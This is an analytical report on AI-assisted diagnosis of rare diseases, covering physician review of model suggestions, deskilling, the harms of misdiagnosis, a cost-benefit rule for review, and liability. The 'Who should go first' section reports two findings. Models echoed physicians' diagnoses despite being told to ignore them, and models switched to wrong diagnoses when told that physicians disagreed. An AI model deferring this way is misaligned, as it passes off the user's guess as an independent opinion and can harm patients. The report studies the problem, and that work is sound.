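The closest evidence for rare diseases is the test of RareSeek-R1 with nine physicians. Senior physicians using the system did better than the system alone, while junior physicians using it did worse than the system alone. The formula predicts this difference if senior physicians correct more of the system's errors than junior physicians do, or reject fewer of its right answers.

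The way a system presents its answers can affect how often physicians accept its correct answers and reject its wrong ones. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether the sources that CORA cited supported its answer. When CORA was right and the physician was wrong, physicians switched to its answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a source supported it and 34% of the time if they didn't. When CORA was wrong and the physician was right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions if they thought no source supported CORA's, but in 8 of 23 if they thought one did.

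The last two groups are small, and the researchers did not vary the sources at random, so a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Still, the result is a reason for caution with systems such as DeepRare, whose references can be genuine even when the diagnosis is wrong.

### Who should go first

One proposed safeguard is for physicians to make their own diagnosis before seeing the model's. In a trial by Everett and colleagues, 43 physicians answered first and then consulted the customised GPT-4, while 27 saw its analysis before answering. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82% after revising their answers.

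The 3-point difference could be chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. Physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts of the score that matter most for patients.

This doesn't mean that models should answer first on rare diseases. GPT-4 alone scored 87% on these cases, so physicians who followed it closely would have done well. Following a model closely is much riskier when most of its first suggestions are wrong. Even with this accurate model, when physicians answered first and then consulted it, their score for diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases.

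Physicians who make their own diagnoses first can influence the model's answer if they then show it those diagnoses. Everett and colleagues had physicians paste their diagnoses into the system along with the case. The model was instructed to disregard them and produce an independent list. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the model had received them beforehand, compared with 3% when the model went first.

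If a physician mentions a suspected diagnosis, the model may repeat it, and the physician may mistake this for a second opinion. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that models also sometimes changed their diagnosis to a wrong one after being told that one or more physicians disagreed with them and believed the wrong one.

The simplest remedy is for physicians to write down their own diagnosis first, then give the model only the facts of the case. The kidney and skin trials used a similar arrangement, in which physicians answered first and the model's suggestions did not depend on their answers. Neither trial tested the opposite order, so they can't show how much the arrangement helped.

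Writing down a diagnosis first may also make physicians reluctant to give it up, which might partly explain why they passed over so many of GPT-5's right suggestions. That risk may be worth taking to protect a first diagnosis of an ordinary disease, which is probably right, but there is less reason to take it with rare diseases, where the first diagnosis is usually wrong. For these, physicians might do better to write down the findings that any diagnosis must explain and then check each of the model's suggestions against them. None of these trials tested that approach.

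### Loss of skill

Physicians could also get worse at catching errors if they come to depend on models. The best-known evidence comes from a colonoscopy study at four Polish centres, described in The New York Times' *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* Doctors in the study used a tool that drew a box around suspicious growths on the screen. Once they were used to the tool, they found fewer precancerous growths when they worked without it.

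Evidence of this kind is still scarce. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that researchers don't yet know whether AI tools make doctors better or worse over time. In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) cites a survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

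The colonoscopy result may not apply to rare diseases. Spotting a growth is a visual skill that specialists practise every working day, but most physicians have never diagnosed a particular ultra-rare disease, so they have no such skill to lose. They could still lose the more general habit of noticing when a patient's symptoms don't fit the obvious diagnosis. Physicians need that habit at the first visit, before anyone has thought of asking a model about rare diseases, and they need it when reviewing a model's answer, to doubt a suggestion that is plausible but wrong.

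Trainees may be at greater risk than experienced physicians because they might never develop the habit. In *AI made me a better doctor* (The Straits Times, 2026), physician Rachael Bedard argues that AI has improved her own work, but she worries about its effect on her students and residents. Her essay is a personal account, but it is consistent with the mammography experiment, in which the least experienced readers were the most easily misled.

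Others reply that medicine has faced worries about lost skills before. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, says he once feared that younger surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without open surgery.

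His example shows that losing an old skill can be harmless once people no longer need it as a backup for the new technology. Diagnosis of the rarest diseases hasn't reached that point, because the models are still wrong about most of these patients. A wrong diagnosis is also usually harder to notice than a surgical complication, and can go unnoticed for years.

In a random sample of cases, a hospital could ask physicians to record their own diagnosis before opening the model, to check whether they are losing skill. If those first diagnoses became less accurate over the years, the hospital would have a reason to change how it trains physicians or when it lets them use the model. The same records would let it estimate c and o for its own staff, although it might take years to collect enough confirmed rare diagnoses for reliable estimates.

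## What a wrong diagnosis costs and how much review it justifies

When physicians miss a model's errors, the harm depends on how they use its suggestions. Suppose half the suggestions are wrong. A physician who only adds them to a list of diseases to read about loses a few minutes to each error, but one who starts a dangerous treatment because of a wrong suggestion could kill the patient. A hospital therefore can't decide how much checking the model needs from its error rate alone.

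### What a wrong answer does to a patient

Most of the evidence on harm comes from mistakes that physicians made without AI, but a wrong diagnosis probably does much the same harm whether it came from a physician or a model. Of the 4,756 people who reported a misdiagnosis in the European survey by Faye and colleagues, 68% said it had delayed the right care, 59% said it had prevented the right care, and 52% said it had led to inappropriate care. Misdiagnosed respondents waited an average of 5.6 years for the right diagnosis, compared with 2.2 years for the others. Misdiagnosis may not explain the whole gap, because diseases that are hard to recognise are misdiagnosed more often and also take longer to identify. In China, 65.5% of the patients in *How Do Patients and Doctors Perceive Medical Services for Rare Diseases* had a wrong diagnosis before the right one, and more than 16% went to at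 least five hospitals.

*Repercussions of Diagnostic Delay in Rare Diseases* (Batista, Valente and colleagues, 2026) reviews 23 studies of what happens to patients whose rare disease is diagnosed late. The clearest harm is that a treatable disease goes untreated. Dopa-responsive dystonia is a movement disorder that usually improves with levodopa, a common drug for Parkinson's disease, yet patients in one study waited an average of 5.6 years for a diagnosis. In published cases, patients diagnosed later were less likely to recover fully.

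Many of these patients first received a wrong diagnosis, most often cerebral palsy, and some had surgery because of it. Those who had surgery waited even longer for the right diagnosis. An operation can make a diagnosis look settled, so that later physicians attribute each new symptom to it. A language model could strengthen this effect if someone copies its wrong diagnosis into the record. The next physician may take it for a colleague's finding, and another model may repeat it.

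A wrong diagnosis can also lead to years of needless medication. Many patients with idiopathic subglottic stenosis, a narrowing of the windpipe just below the vocal cords, took inhaled steroids for asthma they didn't have.

False reassurance harms patients by ending the search for a diagnosis. In a study of nine Japanese patients with hereditary angioedema, which causes attacks of swelling, more than half stopped going to hospital because their tests kept coming back normal. A model's list of common illnesses could have the same effect. So could a negative result from the wrong test, which the patient with PIK3CA-related overgrowth in RaDaR's study had already received.

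A wrong genetic diagnosis can also harm relatives. If both parents carry a variant for a recessive disease, each further child has a 1 in 4 chance of having the disease. If these parents are wrongly told that their child's condition came from a new mutation, they may believe the risk is close to zero. Any prenatal test they have will look for the wrong variant and come back normal. The opposite mistake could lead a couple to give up on having another child when the real risk was tiny. Batista and colleagues note that a late diagnosis also deprives families of proper genetic counselling. But a family that knows it has no diagnosis can at least plan with that in mind.

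### A disease with a closing treatment window

Delayed diagnosis does the most damage when a treatment can work only during a short period. In metachromatic leukodystrophy, an inherited lack of one enzyme lets fatty substances build up and destroy the insulation around nerves. Children with the early forms typically lose the ability to walk or communicate within months of their first symptoms, according to *A study on the quality of life and burden of informal caregivers*, and many die before age ten. The 13 Polish patients in that study were diagnosed at an average age of 4.8 years.

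Doctors can now treat the early forms of metachromatic leukodystrophy by correcting the child's blood stem cells and returning them to the body, but most children are diagnosed too late. *Clinical management of metachromatic leukodystrophy cases* (Laugwitz, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this therapy does much less once neurological symptoms have begun.

Many of these children had already seen doctors about early signs. *Characterizing Diagnostic Delays in Metachromatic Leukodystrophy* (Mohajer, Sevagamoorthy and colleagues, 2025) traced the US insurance claims of 174 children diagnosed by age six. Neurological problems, such as delayed milestones or an unsteady walk, appeared in the claims of 138 children, a median of 257 days before the diagnosis. Eye problems appeared in the claims of 46, about a year before the diagnosis.

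A model that suggested the disease at one of those visits might have kept treatment possible for some children, but not all. In the form that starts before age two and a half, the therapy has shown a benefit only when given before symptoms appear, so a suggestion based on neurological symptoms would come too late for that child. It could still help a younger sibling, whom doctors could test and treat in time.

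Screening newborns avoids the problem. Laugwitz and colleagues describe pilot programmes in Germany and Austria that tested 359,282 babies and found nine with the disease and no false positives. Seven were likely to develop an early form, and doctors referred them for gene therapy. All the treated infants still had normal neurological function at their latest check, a median of 18.5 months after treatment. This follow-up is short for a lifelong disease, but many untreated children would have begun to decline by then.

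### Harm from what a model leaves out

A missed disease is an error of omission, and omissions seem to cause most of the serious harm in models' medical advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurement of this. It took 100 questions that primary care physicians had sent to specialists at Stanford and listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in response, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Panels of three physicians rated how much good or harm each action would do. A model made an error of commission if it recommended a harmful action and an error of omission if it left out a needed one.

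The models made errors that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. Recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst model was better than no advice.

The omission figure is probably somewhat high. The scoring program often counted an action as missing if the model implied it without stating it, and many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up. Wu and colleagues warn that their percentages describe a selected set of cases and are not rates of harm to real patients.

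*IatroBench* (2026) found the same imbalance in six models. Their average scores for harm by omission ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while none scored above 0.61 for harm by commission. Anthropic's Claude Opus, one of the six models, also did the scoring, so its own low scores deserve some caution. Neither benchmark tested rare diseases specifically, but in rare disease cases, too, models often leave the correct disease off their lists of possible diagnoses.

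A physician who only accepts or rejects the diseases on a list can't find one that is missing from it. To find it, the physician has to ask which of the patient's findings none of the listed diseases explains.

Physicians can also make omissions of their own. Wu and colleagues had 101 generalist physicians write treatment plans, some with access to GPT-5.4. Access improved the plans, but the physicians often left out good recommendations from the model. If they had included everything it recommended, their scores would have been higher and would have exceeded the model's in those conversations.

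### When review is worth its cost

Review can therefore prevent harm and also cause it. A simple rule compares the two. Let e be the share of the model's suggestions that are wrong, and c the share of those errors that the reviewer stops. Let H be the harm if someone acts on a wrong suggestion. The reviewer also rejects a share o of the right suggestions, each of which would have brought the patient a benefit B. Finally, K is the cost of the review itself, including any harm from the delay. Review is worthwhile when:

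e × c × H > (1 − e) × o × B + K

Here c includes cases in which physicians stop a wrong diagnosis without finding the right one. The earlier formula for joint accuracy excluded those cases.

Suppose that half of the model's suggestions are wrong (e = 0.5), and that physicians reject 60% of the wrong ones (c = 0.6) and 10% of the correct ones (o = 0.1). A correct suggestion brings 40 units of benefit (B = 40), on the same arbitrary scale as harm. If a wrong suggestion does 100 units of harm, review prevents 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 30 units of harm per suggestion and loses 0.5 × 0.1 × 40 = 2 units of benefit. It is therefore worthwhile if the resources it uses are worth less than 28 units. If a wrong suggestion does only 5 units of harm, review prevents 1.5 units and still loses 2, so it does more harm than good even before counting the resources it uses. Without counting those resources, review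 breaks even when a wrong suggestion does about 6.7 units of harm.

The result depends heavily on the share of errors the reviewer catches, which is probably low for the rarest diseases. If the reviewer caught only one error in ten, review would prevent 5 units of harm in the first example instead of 30. Review would then be worthwhile only if its burden were less than 3 units.

The rule also has a limit that is easy to overlook. It compares review with accepting every suggestion, and review can win that comparison while the result is still bad for patients. In the example with 100 units of harm, accepting everything gives an average result of 20 − 50 = −30 per suggestion. With review, the patient keeps 18 units of benefit and suffers 20 units of harm from the errors that get through. The result is −2, before the cost of the review. Patients would be slightly better off if nobody acted on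 the model at all. A hospital should therefore also check that the reviewed suggestions do more good than harm:

(1 − e) × (1 − o) × B > e × (1 − c) × H + K

### Matching the check to the step

A suggestion usually passes through several steps before it affects treatment, and errors do more harm at later steps. The table applies both formulas to four steps. All four use the error, catch and rejection rates from the example and a benefit of 40, although a real suggestion would bring little benefit until someone confirmed it. The harm and cost figures are invented.

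| Step | Harm of an error | Cost of review | Average result without review | Average result with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a disease to a list | 1 | 0.5 | 19.5 | 17.3 |
| Ordering a cheap test | 5 | 1 | 17.5 | 16.0 |
| Telling a family | 60 | 5 | −10 | 1 |
| Starting a risky treatment | 200 | 10 | −80 | −32 |

When a model adds a disease to a list of possible diagnoses, review does more harm than good, because the reviewer may remove the right answer. The physician should still note that the disease came from a model and that nobody has checked it, because a later reader could otherwise mistake it for a finding.

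A cheap, safe test doesn't need a specialist's approval either, at least in a clinic where half the suggestions are right. But review would be worthwhile in an ordinary clinic, where only about 1 in 13 flagged patients had a rare disease in the earlier illustration. At that rate, reviewing each test would prevent about 2.8 units of harm, which outweighs the 1 unit for the review itself and the 0.3 units of lost benefit.

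At this step, the physician should compare the patient with an independent description of the disease, such as its Orphanet entry or a published review, instead of relying on the model's summary. The physician should also write down what a negative result would rule out, which is sometimes very little.

The physician needs a confirmatory test, as in the Boston protocol, before telling a family that a child has a genetic disease. In the table, telling the family after only an ordinary review is barely worthwhile, and the family may rely on the diagnosis in family planning. Many diseases have no confirmatory test. For these, the physician can describe the diagnosis as a suspicion and explain what could change it, which gives the family most of the benefit of a diagnosis and makes an error easier to correct.

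Starting a risky treatment is the only step in the table that still does more harm than good after review, because an ordinary reviewer stops too few errors. If a set of tests with the same cost instead stopped 95% of errors and wrongly rejected only 5% of correct diagnoses, the average result would rise from −32 to 4.

The programmes for metachromatic leukodystrophy show what such a check involves. After a positive screen, doctors measured the enzyme in the baby's white blood cells and the fatty substances in the urine, and repeated the gene sequencing on fresh blood from the baby and both parents. A panel of European specialists then discussed each case. At the first meeting, it agreed on a recommendation for eight of the nine babies and asked for more tests on the ninth. The specialists also had to decide when to treat. Two babies had the disease but were likely to develop symptoms late,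 so doctors monitored them instead of treating them at once.

Starting with the first test, physicians should record which findings support the diagnosis, which don't fit, and which sources or tests they relied on. A later physician can't tell from the diagnosis alone how confident anyone was in it, but can reopen the question if the record shows that it rested on one weak clue.

### When specialists are scarce

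The strongest objection to this scheme is that careful review takes time from people who are already in short supply. "The bottleneck is time," Catherine Brownstein of the Boston team told OpenAI. Wu and colleagues argue that anyone worried about harm from AI should ask "compared with what?", since access to specialists is limited and inaction can be very harmful.

The point is fair, but the comparison with doing nothing makes the models look better than they should. A patient who can't see a specialist usually still gets some care from a general physician. It is more useful to compare the models with that physician's unaided plan, which was also worse on average than a plan made with GPT-5.4.

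Waiting for review can easily cancel out the time a model saves. Chen and colleagues report that RaDaR's average lead over physicians was only 1.9 months (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.2 months). The lead was longer than three months for only 13 of the 113 patients. If each suggestion had to wait two months for a specialist's approval, the wait would cancel out the average lead.

The rule can include the harm of waiting. Suppose that waiting for a specialist adds 15 units of harm to the step of telling a family. Review then prevents 18 units but adds 22, so the first formula no longer justifies it. But dropping review leaves an average result of −10, which does not support telling families about unchecked diagnoses. A better answer is to order the confirmatory test immediately and use the specialist's time to interpret the result. The low-risk steps then proceed without waiting, and specialists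 see fewer cases, with more evidence for each.

Thorough checking can be quick if a hospital prepares for it. In the German and Austrian programmes, confirmatory tests took a median of about nine days after doctors recalled the baby. Treatment took much longer to arrange. Doctors collected stem cells a median of 2.2 months after deciding to treat, and returned the corrected cells about two and a half months later. However, these babies went to an expert centre with an agreed plan for a single disease. A hospital that receives suggestions about thousands of diseases can't prepare a plan for each.

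Another model could do some of the early checking. Wu and colleagues found that review by a model from a different company improved advice by an average of 2.6 percentage points more than a model's review of its own work. The improvement depended on a strong model making the final revision. Such checking could remove some obvious mistakes before a specialist sees the case, though probably fewer for the rarest diseases.

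### Who is liable for a reviewed mistake

In the United States, the physician or hospital that acts on a wrong suggestion usually carries the legal risk. Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, says providers in most states remain liable when they use an AI tool (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). An expert interviewed by Medical Economics (2026) says several states hold the medical professional ultimately responsible for approving or rejecting AI recommendations. Many software contracts also require a physician's approval and disclaim most of the vendor's liability.

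Courts generally treat a wrong diagnosis as malpractice only if the physician gave worse care than a competent physician in the same specialty would have given. A new restatement of the law, an influential summary that judges often consult, encourages courts to rely less on what doctors customarily do and more on what is reasonable in light of current evidence (Medical Economics, 2025). If AI tools prove useful and become common, courts may expect a reasonable physician to use them.

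*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that physicians who disagree with a model could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. That would give them a reason to accept doubtful suggestions, or to order tests mainly to protect themselves. Either response would weaken review, because its value depends on physicians being willing to reject the model's suggestions.

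How physicians work with AI may also affect how jurors judge them. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a mock trial over a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Jurors sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had done an AI-assisted double read than after a single read. A written record of why a physician rejected an AI's suggestion might also help, though the experiment did not test that.

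The American Medical Association wants physicians to bear less of the liability when AI products harm patients. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the association called for laws to protect physicians who had used such a product as intended. It also wants AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations. The association says that a hospital or insurer that requires physicians to use a particular product should be responsible for the harm the product's errors cause.

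These are proposals, but they suit rare diseases well because a developer can find out which diseases its model has learned and how often it fails on the others, which a physician with one patient cannot do. Tanner reports that Utah is considering shared liability, and that Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there, has bought malpractice insurance.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier to claim against developers. It covers software and AI systems placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). Older products stay under the previous rules unless an update changes them substantially. Manufacturers will be liable for harm from a defective product even if they were not at fault, and, according to Inside Privacy, patients will be able to recover damages for psychological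 harm. Germany's version takes effect on the same date. The law firm Pinsent Masons says that it applies to AI tools that support medical decisions, removes the previous cap on damages and makes it easier for claimants to obtain evidence.

A patient will still have to show that the product was defective, and a wrong suggestion may not be enough. If a developer discloses that its model's first answer is wrong more than half the time, a court could decide that users should have expected errors. The patient might then have to claim against the physician or hospital under national negligence law. A separate AI Liability Directive was meant to help with claims based on fault, but the EU withdrew the proposal. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament were divided in October 2026 over whether to bring such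 rules back.
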